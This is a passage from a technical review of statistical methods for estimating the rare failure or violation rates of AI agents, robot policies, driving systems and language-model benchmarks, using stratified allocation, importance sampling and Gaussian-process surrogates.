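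### Dividing 200 runs between ordinary and risky settings

Even without a surrogate, an evaluator can gain precision by testing risky settings more often than they occur and then weighting the results. Suppose ordinary settings make up 95% of use and have a violation rate of 0.2%, while risky ones make up 5% and have a rate of 10%. The overall rate is

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.69%

The risky settings contribute 0.50 of those 0.69 points. If the evaluator makes nᵢ runs in group i and weights each group's observed rate by its share of use, the variance of her estimate is

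Σᵢ wᵢ² vᵢ(1 − vᵢ) / nᵢ

This is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to wᵢ√(vᵢ(1 − vᵢ)), a rule called Neyman allocation. That product is 0.0424 for the ordinary group and 0.0150 for the risky one, so the risky group should get 26% of the runs.

| Division of 200 runs | Ordinary | Risky | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By share of use | 190 | 10 | 0.57 points |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 0.45 points |
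| Best | 148 | 52 | 0.41 points |
| Mostly risky | 50 | 150 | 0.61 points |

Dividing the runs among settings in proportion to their use would take about 390 runs to match the best division. Putting most of the runs into risky settings is slightly worse than dividing them by use, because ordinary settings have 95% of the weight in the deployment-wide rate, so even a small error in their rate matters.

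The best way to divide runs among settings depends on the violation rates, which the evaluator doesn't yet know. She can estimate them with a pilot or use the surrogate's estimates. A moderately wrong division is only slightly worse than the best one, as the equal split shows.

The stated error needs more caution because 148 ordinary runs at a rate of 0.2% have a 74% chance of producing no violations. The usual formula would then set the ordinary rate to zero and give a standard error of around 0.2 points instead of 0.41. But 148 runs without a violation are compatible with a rate of up to 2.0%, which would add 1.9 points to the average. When violations in ordinary use are this rare, 200 runs are too few to estimate the overall rate precisely, however the evaluator divides them.

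### Small failure regions and importance sampling

The weighting example assumes that the evaluator knows which settings are risky. Suppose instead that, unknown to her, a dangerous combination of factors covers 1% of the settings and has a violation rate of 30%. If she spreads 200 runs evenly across the settings, the chance of seeing no violation from that region is 0.997²⁰⁰, or 55%. If she sees none, the fitted surrogate would predict a low rate there, with narrow intervals if its length scales are long. An acquisition rule that uses this surrogate is unlikely to send more runs to the region.

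*Importance sampling* uses the surrogate to choose runs but doesn't rely on it for the answer. The evaluator draws settings from a proposal distribution q(x) that favours the ones the surrogate considers risky. She then weights each outcome y (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise) by how much more often the setting occurs in use than in her tests:

Â = (1/n) Σᵢ [w(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] yᵢ

The expected value of each term is Σ q(x) · [w(x)/q(x)] · v(x) = Σ w(x)v(x), which is the deployment rate. The surrogate doesn't appear in this result, so a bad surrogate makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. This holds only if q(x) is above zero in every setting that occurs in deployment and can produce a violation, and if the weights use the correct deployment distribution.

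A simple way to satisfy the condition is a *defensive mixture*, which draws a share α of the runs from the surrogate's proposal s(x) and the rest from the deployment distribution:

q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) w(x)

No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, a misleading surrogate wastes at most half the runs. In the example with a 0.69% overall rate, 200 runs would have a standard error of at most 0.83 percentage points, compared with 0.59 for random sampling from deployment.

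An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the whole test, but a company that runs the test once can still get an estimate that is wrong. If the surrogate misses the dangerous 1% and that region also accounts for 1% of use, only the 100 runs drawn from deployment are likely to reach it. There is a 74% chance that those runs produce no violation there, in which case the estimate leaves out the 0.3 percentage points that the region contributes to the overall rate.

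Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, add a guarantee that allows for such bad luck. With confidence 1 − β, the true failure probability is at most

Â + √(2V ln(2/β) / n) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)(1 − α))

where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. They used a Gaussian process to locate the failures of a simulated cruise controller and a simulated drone. For the drone, a million simulations with α = 0.15 gave an upper limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling and a true value of about 1.37%. The surrogate had missed some of the failures, so Dietrich and colleagues kept α low.

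The guarantee requires many runs. With 200 runs, α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, its last term alone is 8.7 percentage points, and reducing that term to below 0.1 points takes about 17,000 runs. DNV, an assurance company that employs one of the researchers behind this work, also describes the limit as conditional on a realistic simulator and the right operating distribution in its account of the work, *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*.

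### Failure thresholds and violation rates

Most research on surrogate-guided importance sampling comes from engineering, where a setting usually determines the outcome. A beam with given dimensions and load either bends too far or it doesn't, so v(x) is always 0 or 1. But an agent that samples its outputs can have a violation rate of 0.2% in one setting and 10% in another.

This difference changes the best proposal distribution. If v(x) is always 0 or 1, the ideal is q(x) ∝ w(x)v(x), which draws only failures. Every weighted outcome then equals the overall failure probability, so the estimate has no variance. If outcomes are random, the ideal is q(x) ∝ w(x)√v(x). In the example with ordinary and risky settings, this again gives a standard error of 0.41 points. Using the engineering formula, w(x)v(x), would give 0.59 points, the same as drawing settings from deployment, even if the evaluator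 knew every violation rate in advance.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, designed their method mainly for deterministic systems that report only success or failure. In each round, Bayesian safety validation makes three runs:

1. One where the surrogate is most uncertain, weighted by how often the setting occurs.
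2. One near the predicted boundary between success and failure, where the surrogate's prediction is close to 50%.
3. One drawn at random from the predicted failure region, in proportion to use.

The weighting by use fades from the first two choices over time, so that the search eventually reaches unusual settings.

On three artificial two-factor problems with known answers, the method had relative errors of 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1% after 999 runs. Choosing settings uniformly at random, with the same Gaussian process, gave errors of 26%, 17% and 5%. An evenly spaced grid did almost as well as the method on the third problem, with an error of 0.3%, but was off by 58% and 26% on the first two. Moss and colleagues also tried leaving out parts of the method on the second problem, with 90 runs, and found that most of the accuracy came from exploration. The full method had an error of 3.6%, exploration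 alone 4.4%, and boundary refinement alone 94%, because refinement tends to find one failure region and stay there.

They then applied the method to a neural network that detects runways in images from a flight simulator. The factors were the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and a failure was a missed runway. Of 999 runs, 571 were failures, whereas sampling from normal operation would have produced about six. The estimated failure probability was 0.58% and settled after just over 400 runs. The test shows that the method finds failures efficiently, but it can't show how accurate the estimate is because the true probability is unknown. An estimate from 999 runs sampled from normal operation would have had a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points.

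For deterministic systems, Moss and colleagues compute the estimate from the surrogate, although they describe it as importance sampling. They evaluate the surrogate on a grid of 250,000 points and add up the operating probability of the points where it predicts failure. The importance weights therefore don't correct the surrogate's mistakes. This calculation would give a violation rate of 0% across the ordinary and risky settings above, because neither group's rate exceeds 50%.

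For random outcomes, the method weights the real results instead. One test used a simulated agent that has to work out its position on a line and then stop. In 100,000 plain runs, the agent never stopped in 0.041% of them. With the method, about 9% of runs were failures, and the estimate varied less than the one from plain sampling while using fewer runs. This test is the most relevant to AI agents, but it had only one factor.

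Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, try to use every run both to train the surrogate and to estimate the failure probability. Their systems return a number, and a run fails when that number exceeds a threshold. After each batch of five runs, they refit a Gaussian process to the numbers and compute the probability of failure for each of ten million settings drawn from normal use. They then build a smooth proposal distribution around the likely failures. A share of the next batch still comes from normal use, and this share shrinks slowly enough that exploration never stops.

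| Problem | Factors | Total runs | True failure probability | Runs until the estimate settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie function, lower threshold | 2 | 505 | 0.20% | 100 |
| Herbie function, higher threshold | 2 | 505 | 0.009% | about 200 |
| Bending beam | 4 | 300 | 0.035% | about 75 |
| Rotating shaft | 5 | 1,050 | 0.0005% | under 100 |

Renganathan and Booth repeated each experiment ten times and report that their estimate was the most accurate of those they compared. They show the errors only in graphs, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. For the shaft, plain sampling would take more than 200,000 runs on average to produce one failure.

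Such savings are possible because each run of a beam or shaft produces a measurement. If a beam bends 15 mm and the limit is 20 mm, the result shows how close it came to failing, and a smooth surrogate can extrapolate from there. A clean run of the email assistant doesn't show how close it came to a leak, and the assistant might leak in another run in the same setting.

The estimate can also depend entirely on the surrogate, even though it includes a correction for the surrogate's errors. The correction is the weighted average of those errors on past runs, and it is added to the surrogate's own failure probability. But a Gaussian process fitted to noise-free measurements passes through every one of them, so its errors on the training runs are zero, and so is the correction. To measure the surrogate's errors, an evaluator would need fresh runs that were not used in the fit. Gao and Karniadakis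 (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, note a related difficulty with many factors, where a surrogate that is accurate everywhere may require too many computationally demanding runs. They refine theirs mainly where the proposal distribution concentrates.

Correcting the surrogate with fresh runs also works for agents, but the gain can be small. In the example with a 0.69% overall rate and 200 fresh deployment runs, even a perfect surrogate lowers the standard error only from 0.59 to 0.57 percentage points, because nearly all the noise comes from chance within each setting rather than differences between settings. The evaluator could remove that chance by fixing the agent's random seed and treating the seed as another factor. But neighbouring seeds are unrelated, so a Gaussian process couldn't learn anything from one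 seed about the next.

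## Experiments on simulated agents and physical robots

A robot policy is usually a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Like a language model, it learned its behaviour from examples or by trial and error, and nobody can determine its failure rate by reading its code. Its deployment settings are easier to compare than a language model's because physical quantities describe most of what varies between them. Moving a block one centimetre to the left hardly changes the setting, so a kernel that depends on distance is a reasonable first choice.

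### 2,331 trials of a robot arm

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned π0, a general-purpose model for controlling robots, to do three tasks with one arm: pick up a blue block, set a cup upright, and take the lid off a pot and put a green block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the height of the table (1, 2 or 3 inches above a reference level) and the view of one camera (from the back, the right or in between). After they excluded positions the arm couldn't reach, 804 settings remained for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the third. They ran the robot once in every setting. Each run took about a minute, for a total of 39 hours.

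Because every result was recorded, they could replay the testing process as often as they liked. Each replay was limited to 100 trials. The first 30 were chosen at random, and an acquisition rule then picked the rest one at a time. The surrogates were Gaussian processes, deep ensembles (here four small neural networks, whose disagreement indicates uncertainty), and networks that output a whole probability distribution. These were compared with a Gaussian process fitted to trials chosen entirely at random.

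Active selection typically matched random testing's best root-mean-square error with 20 to 40 fewer trials. It matched random testing's best log-likelihood, which also rewards accurate uncertainty, with 50 to 65 fewer. Its results also varied less between replays, which matters to an evaluator who will run the test only once. Still, random testing was a strong baseline, and at a minute per trial, 20 to 40 fewer trials means 20 to 40 minutes less testing per task.

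The random baseline also used a surrogate, so these figures measure the gain from choosing trials well and exclude the surrogate's own contribution. For the first two tasks, 100 trials cover only an eighth of the settings, and without some model the evaluator would have no estimate for the other 704.

A deep ensemble combined with the information-gain rule did best overall. Under the same rule, the Gaussian process was competitive on prediction error but not on log-likelihood, which is a weakness because the method's main attraction is its uncertainty estimates.

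Liao and colleagues also report that the effects of unfamiliar conditions were roughly additive. The training demonstrations didn't include the in-between camera view or the 2-inch table, and using both together lowered the score by about as much as the two separate drops combined. If this were true of factors in general, an additive model would be enough, and testing would be much cheaper. But a follow-up experiment in the same paper contains a counterexample. It gives these mean scores, out of 6, for the pot task on one half of the table:

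| | Back camera | Right camera |
|---|---|---|
| Table at 1 inch | 3.43 | 1.00 |
| Table at 3 inches | 4.06 | 3.83 |

If the effects of table height and camera were additive, the low table with the right camera would have a mean score of 3.43 + 3.83 − 4.06 = 3.20, but the actual mean was 1.00. Chance is an unlikely explanation because each mean covers about 54 settings. The training demonstrations included both heights and both cameras. An evaluator who had tested only the other three combinations would have greatly overestimated the robot's score on this one, much like the evaluator who tests a browser and file search separately but never together.

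The scores measure progress on the task rather than a violation rate. For the blue block, the robot earned 0.5 points for moving within 10 cm, 1.5 for touching the block and 2 for grasping it, so even a failed trial showed how close it came. Liao and colleagues also assumed that repeat trials would give the same result, because the policy had behaved consistently in the settings they repeated. A robot that drops the cup in 5% of attempts at a given position would probably have a perfect score there.

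### Searching for failures

Training a reinforcement-learning agent by trial and error produces a log of thousands of settings, each marked as a pass or a failure. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) present INDAGO, a tool that trains a neural-network classifier on this log, searches for settings where the classifier predicts failure, and runs the trained agent only in those. They tested it on three simulated agents: one parks a car, one controls a walking humanoid and one drives a car around a track. INDAGO found 50% more failures, and more varied ones, than a baseline that also used predicted failures but chose among a large number of randomly generated settings.

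INDAGO's successor, INDAGO-Nexus, also rewards settings that differ from those already chosen. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) compared the two tools on the same three agents, using the same kind of classifier. INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 7 distinct kinds of parking failure to INDAGO's 5, and 5.5 kinds of driving failure to INDAGO's 3. Both found one kind on the humanoid. But INDAGO-Nexus found fewer parking failures in total, 10 to INDAGO's 14.5. These counts depend on how each tool searches, so they don't measure how often the agents fail in normal use.

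*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the classifier with a *world model*, a neural network that learns from the log how an episode unfolds step by step. Given a new setting, the model simulates several episodes, including the agent's own actions, and averages the predicted failures. Xu and colleagues compared it with five other surrogates, including a Gaussian process, on the INDAGO tasks.

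The table gives the average precision of three surrogates. Average precision is roughly the share of real failures among the top-ranked settings, averaged over different cut-offs. For a random ranking, it would equal the failure rate in the first row. The last two rows give the number of new failures in 50 runs when each surrogate was an ensemble of ten models and ranked 3,000 candidate settings.

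| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of logged settings where the finished agent fails | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Average precision, Gaussian process | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Average precision, polynomial | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Average precision, DreamTest | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| New failures, Gaussian process | 1.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| New failures, DreamTest | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |

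The Gaussian process did no better than a polynomial, perhaps partly because of its kernel. Xu and colleagues list a single length scale for each task, although the parking and driving tasks have 24 factors and the humanoid has 47, so the model couldn't give irrelevant factors less weight. It also learned only from the settings and their outcomes, whereas DreamTest learned from every step. When Xu and colleagues kept the trained network but skipped the simulated episodes, average precision on the original driving labels fell from 0.39 to 0.18. On the humanoid it hardly changed, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

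DreamTest finds failures but doesn't estimate their frequency. Xu and colleagues trained the network on extra failures, so they treat its score only as a ranking. The failure rates in the table apply only to the settings in the logs. In the driving task, random testing found less than one new failure in 50 runs, whereas a failure rate of 12.8% would produce about six, so the random generator evidently produces a different mix of settings from the log.

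Xu and colleagues also tested the earlier INDAGO evaluations' assumption that logged outcomes would hold for the finished agent. They reran most of the logged settings with that agent, and the outcome changed in 2% of parking settings, 8% of humanoid settings and 10% of driving settings. These percentages are small because most runs pass both times. Among the recorded failures, about 60% in parking and on the humanoid became passes, compared with 38% in driving. Some of these changes happened because the agent had improved since the log entry, and others may be chance. A single rerun can't separate the two, so these logs can't be used to determine how much the violation rate differs between settings.

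### Modelling the probability of failure

The stated target of IRTest is the violation function, which Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) define in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* as the probability that an agent fails given its initial state. They tested a team of predators chasing prey, a team navigating to landmarks without colliding, and a two-legged walker on rough ground. Their surrogate is a neural network that they trained on hundreds of thousands of tests of other agents, then updated after every 5,000 tests of the agent being evaluated.

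After 150,000 tests, average precision had risen from 0.08 to 0.16 for the predators, from 0.12 to 0.59 for the navigators and from 0.18 to 0.27 for the walker. IRTest also produced a higher share of failures than random testing. These results concern how well the network ranks settings. Its outputs can't be used directly as violation rates because Yang and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of failures and passes, which inflates the predicted odds of failure. If 1% of runs fail overall, a well-fitted network trained this way would output 50% for a setting whose true rate is 1%. An evaluator who knows the overall rate can correct for this, but Yang and colleagues don't report how accurate the corrected probabilities would be.

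Yang and colleagues could instead have estimated the overall failure rate by weighting the outcomes of IRTest's tests. IRTest draws these tests from a defensive mixture of normal use and settings that the network predicts to be risky, so the weighted estimate would be unbiased, but they use the weights only for training. Plain random sampling, which tools such as PyDSMC automate, would also have been enough, since 150,000 runs give a margin of 0.35 percentage points by the Hoeffding bound.

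A version designed for fewer tests combines three existing networks and adjusts only how much weight each one gets. After 10,000 tests of the navigators, it had an average precision of 0.54, compared with 0.21 for the version that updates a single network. However, Yang and colleagues had trained one of the three networks on data from the agent they were testing, and that network scored 0.67 by itself. The experiment shows that the method can pick out a good surrogate when one is already available, but an evaluator testing a new agent wouldn't have one.

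### Accident rates in driving simulators

Driving research comes closest to a proper check of these surrogates' estimates, because it has large collections of recorded traffic and simulators fast enough to run all of it. *Towards Affordable On-track Testing for Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) applied Gaussian processes to automated vehicles under their older name, Kriging. *GAS* (2022) instead uses a polynomial surrogate to estimate the probability that a vehicle reaches an unsafe state.

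Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, studied what happens when another car cuts in front of an automated one. A setting is the gap between the cars and the speed at which it changes. They simulated all 414,770 cut-ins in a recorded traffic dataset, and in 0.149% of them the gap shrank to less than 3 metres. They then estimated that rate using a Gaussian process that predicted the smallest gap. With 82 simulations, at least 70% of their repeated estimates were within 10% of the true rate. By our calculation, random sampling would need about 72,000 simulations for the same precision.

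That reduction is far larger than the three- to twentyfold reduction on the stochastic models because the problem is much easier. The automated car follows a fixed equation, and each simulation outputs the smallest gap reached. As with the bending beam, the surrogate therefore only has to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe settings, here in just two dimensions.

Gong and colleagues reduced the computation further by also using a faster simulator with coarser time steps. Three of the four versions they tried roughly halved the total. The coarsest one overstated the accident rate by 217% when used alone, and adding it did not reduce the total.

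A study at Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, used a more realistic problem. In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) used 44,911 recorded driving scenes and 32 simulated replays of each. Because such scenes have no obvious list of factors, the researchers used a neural network to turn the road layout and traffic at the start of each scene into 12 numbers, which they used to measure the distance between scenes. The Gaussian process predicted the time to collision, and they set the near-accident threshold so that exactly 1% of scenes were below it.

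Fitting the surrogate took the equivalent of 50 full evaluations. It was then used to choose about 2,250 scenes for importance sampling. The sample contained 51% of all near-accidents, compared with 5% for random selection. The weighted estimate had a standard error of about 9% of the true rate.

Sinha and colleagues report a variance 15 times smaller than that of random sampling, but their random baseline was unusually noisy, apparently because they drew scenes in proportion to random scores. For a plain random sample of 2,250 scenes, the standard formula gives a variance about five times that of their method. But when they chose the Gaussian process's training scenes at random, the final estimate was no more precise than plain random sampling would have been.

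Even this study removes the randomness within a setting, because Sinha and colleagues summarise the 32 replays of each scene by their 25th percentile. A scene counts as a near-accident only if at least about a quarter of its replays fall below the threshold, so a scene that nearly ends in a crash in 10% of replays counts as safe. They also state that the method depends on a continuous measurement and has limited use when the only result is yes or no.

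### A sudden change with the time of day

A violation rate can change abruptly even when a physical factor, such as the time of day, changes gradually. In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues tested a neural network that uses a wing-mounted camera to steer a taxiing aircraft along the centre line of a simulated runway. Its success rate was high from about 9 a.m. until 1 p.m., then dropped sharply because part of the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. Someone who tested it at 9 a.m., 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. and assumed that the rate varied smoothly would have expected it to stay high in the afternoon.

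The location of dirt on the lens had a similarly uneven effect. He and colleagues covered a small square of the image and varied its position. In most positions the square made little difference, but near the horizon or the front wheel it could send the aircraft far off course. Their surrogate, a tree-based relative of the Gaussian process, can handle such changes because it divides the settings into regions and fits a simple model in each, but it still needs runs on both sides of a change to locate the change.

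### Settings made of words and permissions

The several-hundredfold saving in the cut-in problem is a poor guide to how much a surrogate could save for the email assistant, because the assistant's runs give only a yes or no and its factors are often categories or text.

An evaluator could try to recover some of the lost information by grading runs, as Liao and colleagues did. A run in which the assistant pasted confidential text into a draft to an outsider but never sent it came closer to a leak than one in which it ignored the attack. The grades would help only if these partial steps predict actual leaks. Opening a confidential file may be part of the job, and an assistant that often drafts a dangerous message might reliably stop before sending it. The evaluator would have to check this against real violations, which are scarce.

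Waymo's 12 numbers suggest a way to define distance between text settings, since language models can also turn an email into a list of numbers. But settings with similar content can carry different risks. For example, "forward this to the client" and "don't forward this to the client" would probably be close together, even though they call for opposite actions. For permissions, the low table and the right camera are a more useful precedent, and they give another reason to test pairs of tools together.

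Choosing runs actively is the easiest part to transfer to language-model agents, because it requires only a surrogate and a list of possible settings. Liao and colleagues expect it to save more runs when there are more factors, but they tested only three factors. In the experiments by Letham and colleagues, some adaptive rules did worse than evenly spread runs once there were eight factors. Evaluators should therefore still choose some runs at random.

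## Experiments on language-model benchmarks

A benchmark for language models is a fixed list of questions with a way of grading the answers. If each question counts as a setting, the share of questions a model gets wrong corresponds to the deployment-wide violation rate, and researchers can check any estimate of it by grading every answer. But a kernel needs a rule for which settings are close together, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two questions. Huang, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried two rules in *ProEval* (2026). One treats questions as close if their texts are similar, and the other does so if the same models tend to get them wrong.

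### Similar texts and similar failures

For the first rule, an embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, and the kernel depends on the distance between lists. Huang and colleagues use a Matérn kernel, which is related to the squared exponential but allows rougher functions. The "raw" version uses these embeddings unchanged. The "tuned" version adds a small neural network, trained on earlier models' results so that distances better reflect which questions those models failed.

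The second rule ignores the text. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if earlier model i failed question j and 0 otherwise. With N earlier models, the prior mean for question j is the share that failed it, uⱼ, and the kernel is the ordinary sample covariance:

k(j, l) = Σᵢ (yᵢⱼ − uⱼ)(yᵢₗ − uₗ) / (N − 1)

Suppose two of five earlier models failed question A, the same two failed question B, and only a different model failed question C. A new model's predicted failure rates on A, B and C start at 40%, 40% and 20%. The covariance is 0.3 between A and B, and −0.1 between A and C. With a noise variance of 0.1, if the new model fails A, its predicted failure rate rises to 85% on B and falls to 5% on C.

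This kernel can hide failures that are unique to the new model, which matters for safety. If every earlier model answered a question correctly, the question's variance and all its covariances are zero. The surrogate then predicts with complete certainty that the new model will answer it correctly, whatever that model does on other questions, and nothing in the acquisition rule favors testing it.

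### Eight to 65 times fewer questions

Huang and colleagues tested 16 models from four developers on nine datasets of 700 to 2,000 questions. The budget was 1% of each dataset, or 7 to 20 questions. They chose the questions with the quadrature rule, which picks the question that most reduces the variance of the estimated average.

The main reported result is that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer questions than competing methods to get within one percentage point of the true failure rate. The range comes from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four of the datasets. The researchers counted questions until the estimate first came within a point of the true rate, which they could see only because they had already graded everything. An evaluator without the full results can't tell when to stop, and an estimate can reach the right value by luck and then move away from it.

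The score-based version often reached that accuracy after one or two questions. So few yes-or-no answers contain very little information, so most of the accuracy must come from the earlier models' records.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash, dataset by dataset

The main results give each method's error at the 1% budget, here in percentage points. The last three columns use actively chosen questions.

| Dataset | Plain random sample | Raw embeddings | Tuned embeddings | Other models' scores |
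|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (judging conversations) | 10.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 | 6.7 |
| DIVE (judging generated images) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| GQA (questions about images) | 5.2 | 17.7 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Jigsaw (judging online comments) | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| MMLU (professional law) | 6.3 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step yes-or-no) | 6.2 | 12.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
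| SVAMP (reworded school maths) | 6.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| ToxicChat (judging user messages) | 6.4 | 12.5 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

Other models' scores did better than random sampling on all nine datasets. Raw embeddings did worse than random sampling on seven datasets, and tuned embeddings did worse on five. For this model, nearly all the gain comes from the same questions being hard for different models, and very little comes from smoothness over text.

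The random baseline isn't hard to beat. Gemini 2.5 Flash apparently fails about 4% of SVAMP questions, so guessing a failure rate of zero without any testing would be off by about 4 points, less than the 6.5-point error from a random sample of seven questions. The active rule always picks the same questions, so its results are single runs, and a good or bad figure on one dataset may be luck.

In the four judging datasets, the model labels content and fails when its label disagrees with the human raters' label. A model that mislabels a toxic comment hasn't done anything toxic itself, so these datasets don't measure how often a model behaves unsafely.

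### The other fifteen models

Huang and colleagues published the same comparison for the other 15 models, which gives 131 more pairs of model and dataset. (Two models can't read images.) Active selection beat random sampling in 107 of them with other models' scores, 92 with raw embeddings and 88 with tuned ones. The average errors, in percentage points, show how unusual Gemini 2.5 Flash is:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, random questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash, chosen questions | Other 15 models, random questions | Other 15 models, chosen questions |
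|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 6.7 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Raw embeddings | 9.2 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Tuned embeddings | 5.6 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Other models' scores | 2.7 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

Among the 16 models, raw embeddings did worst and other models' scores did best on Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the scores did almost equally well on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On the 15 models other than Gemini 2.5 Flash, using other models' scores roughly halved the error of random sampling, so random sampling would need about four times as many questions to be as accurate. By the same calculation, it would need about 19 times as many on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

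Active selection helped only when the kernel was good. It lowered the error when the kernel was built from other models' scores, made almost no difference with raw embeddings, and increased the error with tuned embeddings. This makes sense because the selection rule uses the kernel to choose questions that represent the rest.

For the other 15 models, some or all of the raw-embedding version's improvement from 7.6 to 5.2 may again come from difficulty shared across models, rather than from failure rates varying smoothly over text. Huang and colleagues describe this version's prior mean as coming from other models' scores, although elsewhere they attribute identical figures to a neutral prior.

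The new-benchmark scenario is a cleaner test, in which no model has any results and the prior mean is 50% everywhere. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, raw embeddings beat random sampling on six of nine datasets, but their average error was higher (7.1 points versus 6.7) because of a 26-point error on DICES.

The evidence that text similarity alone reduces the number of questions needed is weak. Better embeddings might help, since with 50 StrategyQA questions the error was 9.0 points with the weakest of four embedding models and 4.3 with the best. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash fails about 17% of these questions, and at that rate a random sample of 50 would also be off by about 4.3 points on average.

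### Borrowing from the wrong models

Using other models' scores works only if the new model resembles them. When Huang and colleagues built the prior for GSM8K from just two earlier models and tried every pair, the worst pairs gave errors up to 100 times as large as the best. For Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, the score-based estimate on GSM8K was off by 29.8 points, while random sampling was off by 6.3. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, the score-based estimate was less accurate than random sampling on four of seven datasets.

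ProEval tries to prevent this by grouping models according to which questions they fail on other benchmarks, and learning only from the new model's group. ProEval abstains if that group has fewer than three other models. It abstained in 17 of 78 trials, which lowered the average error from 3.9 points to 2.7. But using every other model, without grouping or abstaining, gave an average error of 2.8 points. The grouping therefore seems to cause most of the large errors that abstaining removes.

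An unusual model does not always get a bad estimate. Qwen 3 32B is an outlier when models are grouped by their SVAMP results, as are Gemma 3 12B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but estimates for it that used other models' scores were off by only 1.6 points on average.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found the same dependence on similarity in an independent comparison, *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark and at most 50 questions for each new model. When the new models were a random selection of all models, one of the simplest methods worked best. It uses randomly chosen questions and predicts the full score with a regression fitted to earlier models. This cut the average error by 37% compared with reporting the average score on the sampled questions. Choosing the questions carefully mattered much less.

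Zhang and colleagues then used the best-performing models as the new ones and the weaker models as the source, as happens when a developer releases a stronger model. Most of the methods no longer beat the plain average. The exception was augmented inverse propensity weighting, which corrects a model's predictions using that model's errors on the sampled questions, much as fresh runs can correct a surrogate. It beat the plain average in both situations, but they call its gains modest.

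### What the unbiasedness theorem assumes

Huang and colleagues also prove that their estimator is unbiased, but the theorem gives only limited protection against such failures. It shows that an estimate with the learned prior equals, on average, the estimate the evaluator would have made with the true prior. It assumes that the new model and all the earlier ones are draws from the same Gaussian process, that every earlier model answered the same questions, that the scores have normal noise, and that the earlier models far outnumber the questions asked. The first assumption excludes a model unlike its predecessors, and yes-or-no scores don't have normal noise.

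A second part of the theorem bounds the gap between the two estimates. With M questions in the dataset, t questions asked and confidence 1 − δ, the gap is at most a√(κ + σ²), where κ is the largest prior variance, σ² is the noise variance, and

a² = 4M(t + 1 + 2√(tL) + 2L − 2/N) / ((N − t − 2)δ), with L = ln(4M/δ)

In the experiments N was at most 15, and t was at least 13 on every dataset except SVAMP. With these values the denominator is zero or negative, so the bound doesn't apply. Huang and colleagues point out that a team developing a model may test so many versions that N exceeds M, but N would have to be far larger than M for the bound to be informative. For 15 questions out of 1,500 at 95% confidence, with a total variance of 0.25, the bound drops below 100 percentage points only with about two million earlier models, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

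### Yes-or-no scores as normal measurements

ProEval fits its regression directly to the zeros and ones, without a link function, as if they were measurements with normal errors. Huang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian-process classifier, which has a link function, and report that it often did worse. The classifier's error was 16.5 points on StrategyQA and 5.2 on SVAMP, compared with 2.2 and 1.7 for the normal model with tuned embeddings.

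They give only those two figures and say that firm conclusions need more work. They fitted the classifier with the Laplace approximation, which Nickisch and Rasmussen had found much less accurate than expectation propagation. This test is also easier for the normal model than a safety evaluation would be. An average over a whole dataset can be accurate even if some individual predictions are below 0% or above 100%, but an evaluator who wants the violation rate in one setting can't use a prediction of −3%.

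### Savings in other studies

Methods that don't rely on other models' answers to the same questions tend to save less. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups questions by how much a surrogate model's answers vary in meaning, then gives the more variable groups more of the budget. This saved an average of 22.9% of the budget compared with uniform sampling. The saving was also moderate when the same allocation rule was used to divide 200 runs between ordinary and risky settings.

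The surrogate can require little compute. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* that it can be smaller than the model under test and doesn't need refitting after each answer.

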